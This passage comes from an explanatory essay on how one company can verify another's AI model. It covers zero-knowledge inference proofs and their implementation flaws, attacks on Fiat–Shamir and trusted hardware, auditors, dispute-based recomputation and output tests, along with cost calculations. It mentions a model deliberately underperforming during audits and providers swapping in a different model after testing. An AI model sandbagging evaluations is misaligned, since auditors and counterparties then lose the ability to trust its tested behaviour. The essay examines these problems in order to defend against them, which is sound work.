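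Identity could also matter again if A offers better terms to commitments it has dealt with before. B would then lose those terms whenever it updated its model, even if the update made the model more cooperative. B could stop A from recognising its model by committing to the same weights with new secret random numbers, which gives an unrelated value. A would then have to judge B on the company's record instead of the model's.

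### Errors in the proof system

Everything so far assumes that false proofs almost never pass. The earlier figure of less than 1 in 10⁷⁵ is the chance that a cheat gets lucky, but a programming mistake can let anyone who knows about it pass a false proof every time.

The programmer may leave out a constraint. To prove that 700 ÷ 9 rounds to 78, B showed that 1395 ≤ 1400 < 1413. For any claimed result q, the full test is

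9(2q − 1) ≤ 1400 < 9(2q + 1).

Without the second inequality, q = 5 passes too, because 81 is less than 1400. A language model performs many divisions, so B might be able to choose false results that turn "defect" into "cooperate". RISC Zero is a zkVM, a system for proving that an ordinary program ran correctly. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* describes a missing constraint in RISC Zero that let its verifier accept impossible results.

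The program may also be wrong. In 2026 Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an unusually efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the security firm forged a better result two weeks later. Google's program simulated a secret circuit and counted its Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of operation. Trail of Bits supplied malformed instructions that the program carried out but didn't count. The forged circuit used almost 6 million Toffoli gates, but Google's verifier accepted a proof that it used none. The cryptography worked correctly, because the flawed program did output a count of zero. Google has since fixed the flaw, which doesn't affect its scientific claims.

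Another kind of mistake involves the public inputs. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik show that six proof systems left some of the claimed values out of the Fiat–Shamir hash. The earlier matrix example shows why this is disastrous. The referee checks the claimed output Y at the random point (3, 5), where

Ỹ(3, 5) = 8 × 19 − 10 × 22 − 12 × 43 + 15 × 50 = 166.

If the hash doesn't cover Y, B can learn the point before it states Y, then change 22 to 25 and 50 to 52. The two changes cancel out, so the total is still 166 and the rest of the honest proof now supports a false output.

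Such flaws could let an attacker "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Developers fixed the six systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Sheoran and Wik partly blame academic papers, which usually describe the interactive version of a protocol and leave programmers to work out what to hash.

Errors can also hurt an honest company. The security firm zkSecurity found seven bugs in three zkVMs, including failures of completeness, where a system can't prove a true statement. If this happened to B, A's model would receive a 0 and defect while B's cooperated, and B would earn 0.

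A can still benefit from an imperfect system. Let β be the chance that B can forge a proof and does so. A earns 3(1 − β) on average by taking part and 1 by defecting without a proof, so it should take part if β is below two thirds. But if A lost 100 points when betrayed, β would have to be below about 2%.

### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

Even a correct implementation may be insecure. The usual security argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function as a source of truly random numbers, but a real hash function is a short public program. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that an attacker can exploit this difference to prove false statements in systems based on GKR, a protocol that uses sumchecks to verify a computation layer by layer, as in the inference proofs described earlier. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) note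 that some of the affected systems secure blockchain networks.

Roughly, the attacker chooses a computation that includes the hash function, so the computation can predict the verifier's "random" challenge and use it to make a false result pass. This wouldn't work against a verifier who chose the challenge truly at random.

In the data exchange, the companies fix the architecture and B chooses only the weights, so the published attack doesn't apply directly. This defence is incomplete, because a large enough network can compute any logical formula, including a hash function. The risk is greater if B can supply its own program, for instance to score a test.

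One possible repair is to allow only computations that are too simple to evaluate the hash function. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, because programmers want fast hash functions and proof systems that can handle large computations. They propose adding a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the computation being proved:

1. The prover hashes the statement and its first message to get a puzzle.
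2. It solves the puzzle.
3. It hashes the statement, the message and the solution to get the challenge.

The verifier can check the solution quickly, but the computation is too short to solve the puzzle, so it can't predict the challenge. Arnon and Yogev argue that this blocks the known attack on GKR. Their security proof covers only three-message protocols in an idealised model, and GKR needs many more messages.

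In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the vulnerable cases highly contrived and doesn't expect practical attacks. The two companies could avoid the problem by having the referee choose the random numbers, since they already trust her to deliver the bits. But the proof would then convince only people who trusted her not to give B the numbers in advance.

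### New limits on hash-based proofs

Some proof systems build their commitments from hash functions instead of elliptic curves. They also rely on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that any two valid encodings differ in many places. The verifier reads the prover's data at a few random positions. If the data differ from every valid encoding in at least a fraction δ of positions, each reading misses the problem with probability at most 1 − δ.

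A larger δ means fewer readings and a smaller proof, but the test has to be secure at that δ. For a code that doubles the length of the data, researchers have proved the test secure up to a δ of about 0.29, but many projects assumed it was secure almost up to 0.5. Reducing the chance of missing a false encoding to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes 100 readings at a δ of 0.5 and about 200 at 0.29.

That assumption, known as the proximity gaps conjecture, is false. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions that widely used proof systems rely on, and two other teams published related results the same week. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) then found attacks that affect settings in use. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simpler counterexample.

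These results changed the security estimates of deployed systems, but the fix is practical. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, switching to fully proven settings roughly doubles the proof size and verification time, while switching to the nearest settings that nobody has disproved adds at most 2–3%. The prover's work, which is by far the largest part of the computation, hardly changes in either case. The results don't affect the commitments in zkLLM, zkGPT and ZKTorch, because those commitments use elliptic curves.

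The estimates may change again. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*, by Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026), reviews the remaining questions and now includes estimates of how much work the known attacks would take. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, asked developers to reach 100 bits of provable security by May 2026 and 128 bits by December. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, it was unclear whether every team would meet these targets. The foundation's *better codes challenge* (2026) invites the public to use AI agents to improve a machine-checked security bound for one such code.

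### Attacks by AI and quantum computers

AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, though the main published results haven't changed the security estimates for the elliptic curves and standard hash functions behind these proofs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affects production systems. In *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) writes that attacking the smallest test version of HAWK now takes about 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it from a US standards process.

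Newer cryptographic schemes have fared worse. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. One was a commitment scheme in which the owner of a commitment could open it to any message. If B used such a scheme, it could attach a proof about one model to any other model.

AI also finds programming errors in proof systems. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how an AI auditor found a critical bug in a code library for OpenVM, a zkVM. The bug let a prover pass off a false equation as true, and many cryptographic checks rely on equations of that type. The developers have fixed the bug, which didn't affect programs that didn't use the library.

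Birch notes that the hundreds of mathematical papers OpenAI released in October 2026 included no cryptography. He also mentions reports that AI companies are quietly testing whether their unreleased models can break important protocols, so the lack of cryptography papers is weak evidence that the foundations are safe.

Quantum computers are a more definite threat to elliptic curves. Google's researchers concluded that the first machines capable of the attack could break a key in as little as nine minutes. A Pedersen commitment would still hide B's weights, but B could open it to any weights it chose. Hash-based commitments avoid this attack, but their proofs are larger.

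## Choosing between a proof and other evidence

Instead of giving A a zero-knowledge proof, B could let an auditor examine its model, run the model on hardware that signs a record of the software it runs, or let A test the model by sending prompts to B's servers. Most of these options cost less than a proof, and some can cover properties that nobody can formalise, but A has to trust more people or accept a higher chance of error.

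| Evidence | What it shows | Whom A must trust | What B reveals | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model meets an exact statement | Nobody, if the proof system is sound | The statement and usually the architecture | About 40–100 times ordinary inference | Programming errors, and properties without a formula |
| Weight hash | One file matches another | Whoever checks which file is running | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Tells A nothing about an unfamiliar model |
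| Hardware attestation | A protected processor ran stated software | The manufacturer and anyone with physical access | The software, but not the weights | Usually a few per cent of speed | Attackers can forge the record |
| Trusted auditor | Whatever the auditor can judge | The auditor | The weights, to the auditor | Skilled labour | Leaks, mistakes and conflicts of interest |
| Recomputation after a dispute | Whether one particular run was correct | An honest party that has the weights | The weights, to that party | A second run when someone objects | The answer comes late |
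| Output tests | Answers resemble those of a reference model | Whoever runs the reference model | Ordinary answers | Tens to thousands of prompts | B can behave well only during the test |

Only the proof lets anyone check B's claim at any later time without access to the weights. But it proves nothing beyond its exact statement. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a valid inference proof doesn't even rule out weights that make the model's computation trivial.

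A hash is enough when A has already tested a model and B wants to use the same one, but B still has to show that the running model matches the hash. B can do this with protected hardware, which can also support a condition on the model's properties.

### Attesting to a property

Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't read or change. When the software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash. A can check the signature against the manufacturer's records. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to graphics processors, so that weights, prompts and answers stay protected as they move between chips.

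The simplest use of attestation is an identity condition, where A accepts the signed record only if it contains the hash of an approved model. For a property condition, the hardware runs a test instead:

1. The companies agree on a test program and publish its hash.
2. B loads the program and its own encrypted weights into the protected area.
3. The hardware runs the test and signs a report with the result and the hashes of the program and the weights.
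4. A checks the signature, the result and the program's hash.
5. When B's model acts in the exchange, the hardware signs the hash of the weights again, together with the prompt and the answer.

A checks that the test program matches an approved copy but accepts any weights that pass the test. For the strict condition, the program would give the model the two agreed prompts and report whether both answers were right. Two inference proofs would establish the same thing. The hardware can test the model in its normal floating-point arithmetic, so B doesn't need a quantised version.

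In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind. The developer can't see the auditor's questions, the auditor can't see the weights, and the score goes into a public log. A user who later sends a prompt receives a signed record that links the answer to the audited model. The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's protected hardware, without a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of unprotected processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues also had to round the weights to 4 bits to save memory, and the model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version.

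Protected graphics processors avoid most of this overhead. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar model on one and found that protection reduced its output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one.

PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended attestation to the whole life of a language model, including fine-tuning, quantisation, testing and conversations. For common operations, it added less than 11% to the running time on protected hardware. B can chain the reports, so that one shows which data B used for fine-tuning and the next shows that the resulting model gave a certain answer. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof of training.

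Checking can add more time when a large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory. B could swap records on the disk after the hardware has checked them, so the system hashes each record as it reads it. This lengthened one analysis of a text collection from 332 minutes to 577.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also describe an older kind of "property attestation", in which a trusted authority publishes a list of configurations that have the property. The verifier accepts any configuration on the list. In practice this is an identity condition that allows several configurations, because a new model doesn't qualify until the authority adds it.

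### How protected hardware fails

Attestation depends on secret keys inside the processor, and anyone who extracts a key can sign false reports. In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the processor's protection. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the equipment for one attack cost less than $1,000, and the attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its products' protection.

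This is a serious problem for the data exchange, because B, the company that stands to gain from a false report, may own the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected from physical attacks. The two companies could therefore run their models at a neutral data centre, but they would then have to trust its staff.

Guards don't stop every attack. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that forges AMD's attestation reports. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged Intel's reports with a small device that someone can install in minutes.

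Attestation also has weaknesses when the hardware is intact. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection to a different machine after the user has verified the right one. If the hardware signs each answer, as in step 5, A can reject an answer from the wrong machine, though that machine may already have received A's data. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers who use several connected Nvidia processors can't yet verify the software that controls the connections. Very large models need such groups of processors.

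Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that A can rely on whichever manufacturer it trusts. However, B's weights would then be on every manufacturer's hardware, and a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak them.

### Auditors and second runs

An auditor can judge qualities that nobody has defined formally, such as whether a model negotiates in good faith. But the auditor usually needs the weights or extensive access to the model, and may leak what it learns, as Goethe's lawyer did. Schnabl and colleagues note that current audits rely on contracts and manual work, that the parties' incentives may conflict with the public interest, and that a model may deliberately underperform during a test. The auditor should record a hash of the weights it examined, because B could otherwise attach the report to another model.

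Another option is to check B's answers only when somebody objects. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes "optimistic" systems in which participants leave deposits and each result stays provisional for a set period. During that period, anyone with the inputs can repeat the computation and dispute the result, and whoever was wrong pays a penalty.

*Verde* (2025) applies this idea to machine learning. If two servers give different outputs, a referee can find the error without repeating the whole computation. Suppose the run has 1,024 steps and both servers have committed to their intermediate results. The referee compares the results halfway through. If they agree, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. She keeps halving the range, and after ten comparisons she has only one step to repeat.

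As Solberg points out, this method needs deterministic computation and an honest party that has the weights. Two rivals with secret models would have to appoint such a party. A would also have to withhold its data until the dispute period ended, or rely on B's deposit to cover the loss.

Ordinary floating-point inference isn't exactly repeatable, because different processors round numbers differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that tolerates these differences. For every 32 tokens, the provider makes a 258-byte record of the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer, which are the least sensitive to rounding. A checker with the weights then runs the finished text through the model in a single pass and compares the numbers.

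In honest runs, at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed in magnitude. When Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed. They set the limit at 38 and had no false alarms or missed substitutions in their tests. Each check took about 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check work by untrusted computers. Checkers could examine a random sample of the work, and because providers didn't know which batches would be checked, they had a reason to do all of them honestly.

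TOPLOC doesn't show that the committed model chose the text. B could have another model write "defect", run the committed model over the finished text, and record genuine values from that run. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could save money this way by writing its answers with a cheaper model. In the one-bit game, the checker could avoid the problem by also looking at which answer the committed model prefers. Ong and colleagues add that small prompt changes and slight retraining are much harder to detect than a completely different model.

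### Testing a model by its answers

Output tests require the least cooperation from B. A sends prompts to B's service and statistically compares the answers with those of a reference model. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, requires a trusted source of answers for each model a provider might claim to offer. Output tests check identity, so A can't use them to find out whether an unfamiliar model is cooperative.

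Even as identity checks, these tests often fail. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text by four language models from text by their quantised versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Another test compared the overall distribution of answers. When 20% of the answers came from a quantised version of a large model, the test raised an alarm only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. The probabilities that a model assigns to each token are more informative, but a provider can refuse to disclose them.

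A completely different model is easier to spot. With 80 samples, the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) caught 78% of such substitutions in one setting. It also raised a false alarm in 8% of cases where the provider had only slightly changed the randomness of the model's answers.

In the data exchange, B needs to cheat only once. It can run the approved model while A is testing, then switch to a model that defects when the real trade begins. By the time A sees the answer "defect", it may have already handed over its data, and a single word is far too little for a statistical test.

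### When a proof is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that a substituted defector goes unnoticed, and let c be the cost of a proof in points. Suppose B has to buy the proof whether or not it plans to cheat, and that both companies defect if A detects the substitution in time. The earlier formula for a false proof then gives B an expected payoff from cheating of

1 + 4q − c.

B earns 3 − c by cooperating honestly, so it has no reason to cheat as long as q is at most 1/2. The proof's cost, c, affects both sides equally, so it doesn't deter cheating. It does affect whether B takes part, because a proof is worthwhile only if c is at most 2.

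The output tests show how much q matters. Before costs, cheating earns 1.88 points if a test misses 22% of substitutions and 4.8 if it misses 95%, compared with 3 for honesty.

Two complications lower the limit on q. If the test wrongly flags an honest model with probability f, the payoff for honesty is only 3 − 2f before costs, and q can be at most (1 − f)/2. With a false-alarm rate of 8%, the limit falls from 50% to 46%. If a cheat can avoid the cost of the evidence, for instance by forging it for free, q can be at most 1/2 − c/4. When c is 1, the limit is 25%.

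If B uses Anthropic's FlashProve on a processor that rents for $2.50 an hour, one batch costs about 15.5 cents, and the one-off commitment to the weights costs another $1.61. The table applies these prices to a small trade in which a point is worth 1 cent and to a large contract in which it is worth $1 million.

| | Small trade | Large contract |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's payoff from mutual cooperation | $0.03 | $3 million |
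| Each company's payoff from mutual defection | $0.01 | $1 million |
| B's payoff from cheating undetected | $0.05 | $5 million |
| Cost of one batch of proofs | 15.5 points | less than a millionth of a point |
| Trades needed to repay the commitment and one batch | 89 | 1 |

A new proof for every small trade would cost nearly eight times the 2 cents that each company gains from cooperating. Even Solberg's 6.4-cent proof, which doesn't hide the weights, would cost more than three times the gain. But in the one-bit game, a single proof of the weak condition remains valid until B changes its model, so B recovers the full $1.77 after 89 trades.

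The stakes also determine how much B would spend to defeat a check. In the small trade, B earns 2 cents more by cheating undetected than by being honest, so B would need 50,000 successful cheats to recover $1,000 spent on equipment for attacking protected hardware. In the large contract, the same equipment could earn B an extra $2 million at once. A record signed by hardware in B's own building is therefore reasonable evidence for a few small trades but poor evidence for the large contract.

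For the contract, A should also want q to be far below 1/2. Any q below 1/2 would deter a company that maximises its expected profit, but B may misjudge its chances or cheat for some other reason. If q were 0.4 and B cheated anyway, A would have a 40% chance of getting nothing from a deal that should have earned it $3 million.

### A procedure for choosing

The companies can work through five questions:

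1. Can they state the property as a formula or a program? If not, they need an auditor's judgment, and a proof or an attested test can cover only a substitute for the property.
2. How many inputs does the property cover? One or two inputs call for inference proofs. For a claim about how often a model misbehaves, the companies can use proofs or an attested test on a random sample. If the property covers every possible message, they should try to replace free text with a fixed form.
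3. How soon does A need the evidence? B can prove a property in advance without delaying the exchange. If B has to prove each new answer, a short one takes minutes and a long agent run takes hours or more, while attestation adds very little delay.
4. Whom do both companies trust? If they trust nobody, they need a proof. If they trust a data centre, they can use attestation there. If they would let a third party hold the weights, that party can audit the models or repeat disputed runs.
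5. How much is at stake? The proof should cost at most 2 points, q should be at most 1/2, and defeating the check should cost B more than it could gain. If one loss would be serious, q should be much lower.

In the small trade, the property is the weak condition, which has an exact formula and covers one input. B can prove it in advance, so speed doesn't matter, and the companies need to trust only the referee who delivers the bits. If B expects to make at least 89 trades with the same weights, it should buy one proof and reuse it. If B updates its model every few trades, an attested test on its own hardware is cheaper, and A can limit the number of trades so that an attack wouldn't be profitable. If the companies expect only a few trades, A can risk a few cents and stop dealing with B after the first bad file.

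The large contract needs several kinds of evidence. Suppose the two agents negotiate in free text for a week before exchanging data. Nobody has a formula for "good data" or "negotiates in good faith", so an auditor should inspect a sample of each company's data and test each committed model. B can also prove that its committed model produced the answers to 3,000 randomly chosen messages, the sample size used for the earlier 0.1% bound. This would cost about $19 in computing.

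Current systems probably could not prove the entire negotiation. The companies could instead run both agents on attested hardware in a neutral data centre and put the final agreement in a short fixed form. B would then attach an inference proof to its answer on that form, which takes only a few minutes.

B could still send bad data that the auditor's sample missed, so A should also ask for a deposit. At a 25% chance of detection, the deposit calculated earlier, more than 8 points, comes to over $8 million. B may be unwilling to tie up that much money. The companies could divide the contract into ten equal deliveries and settle each one before starting the next, which would reduce the required deposit to just over $800,000.
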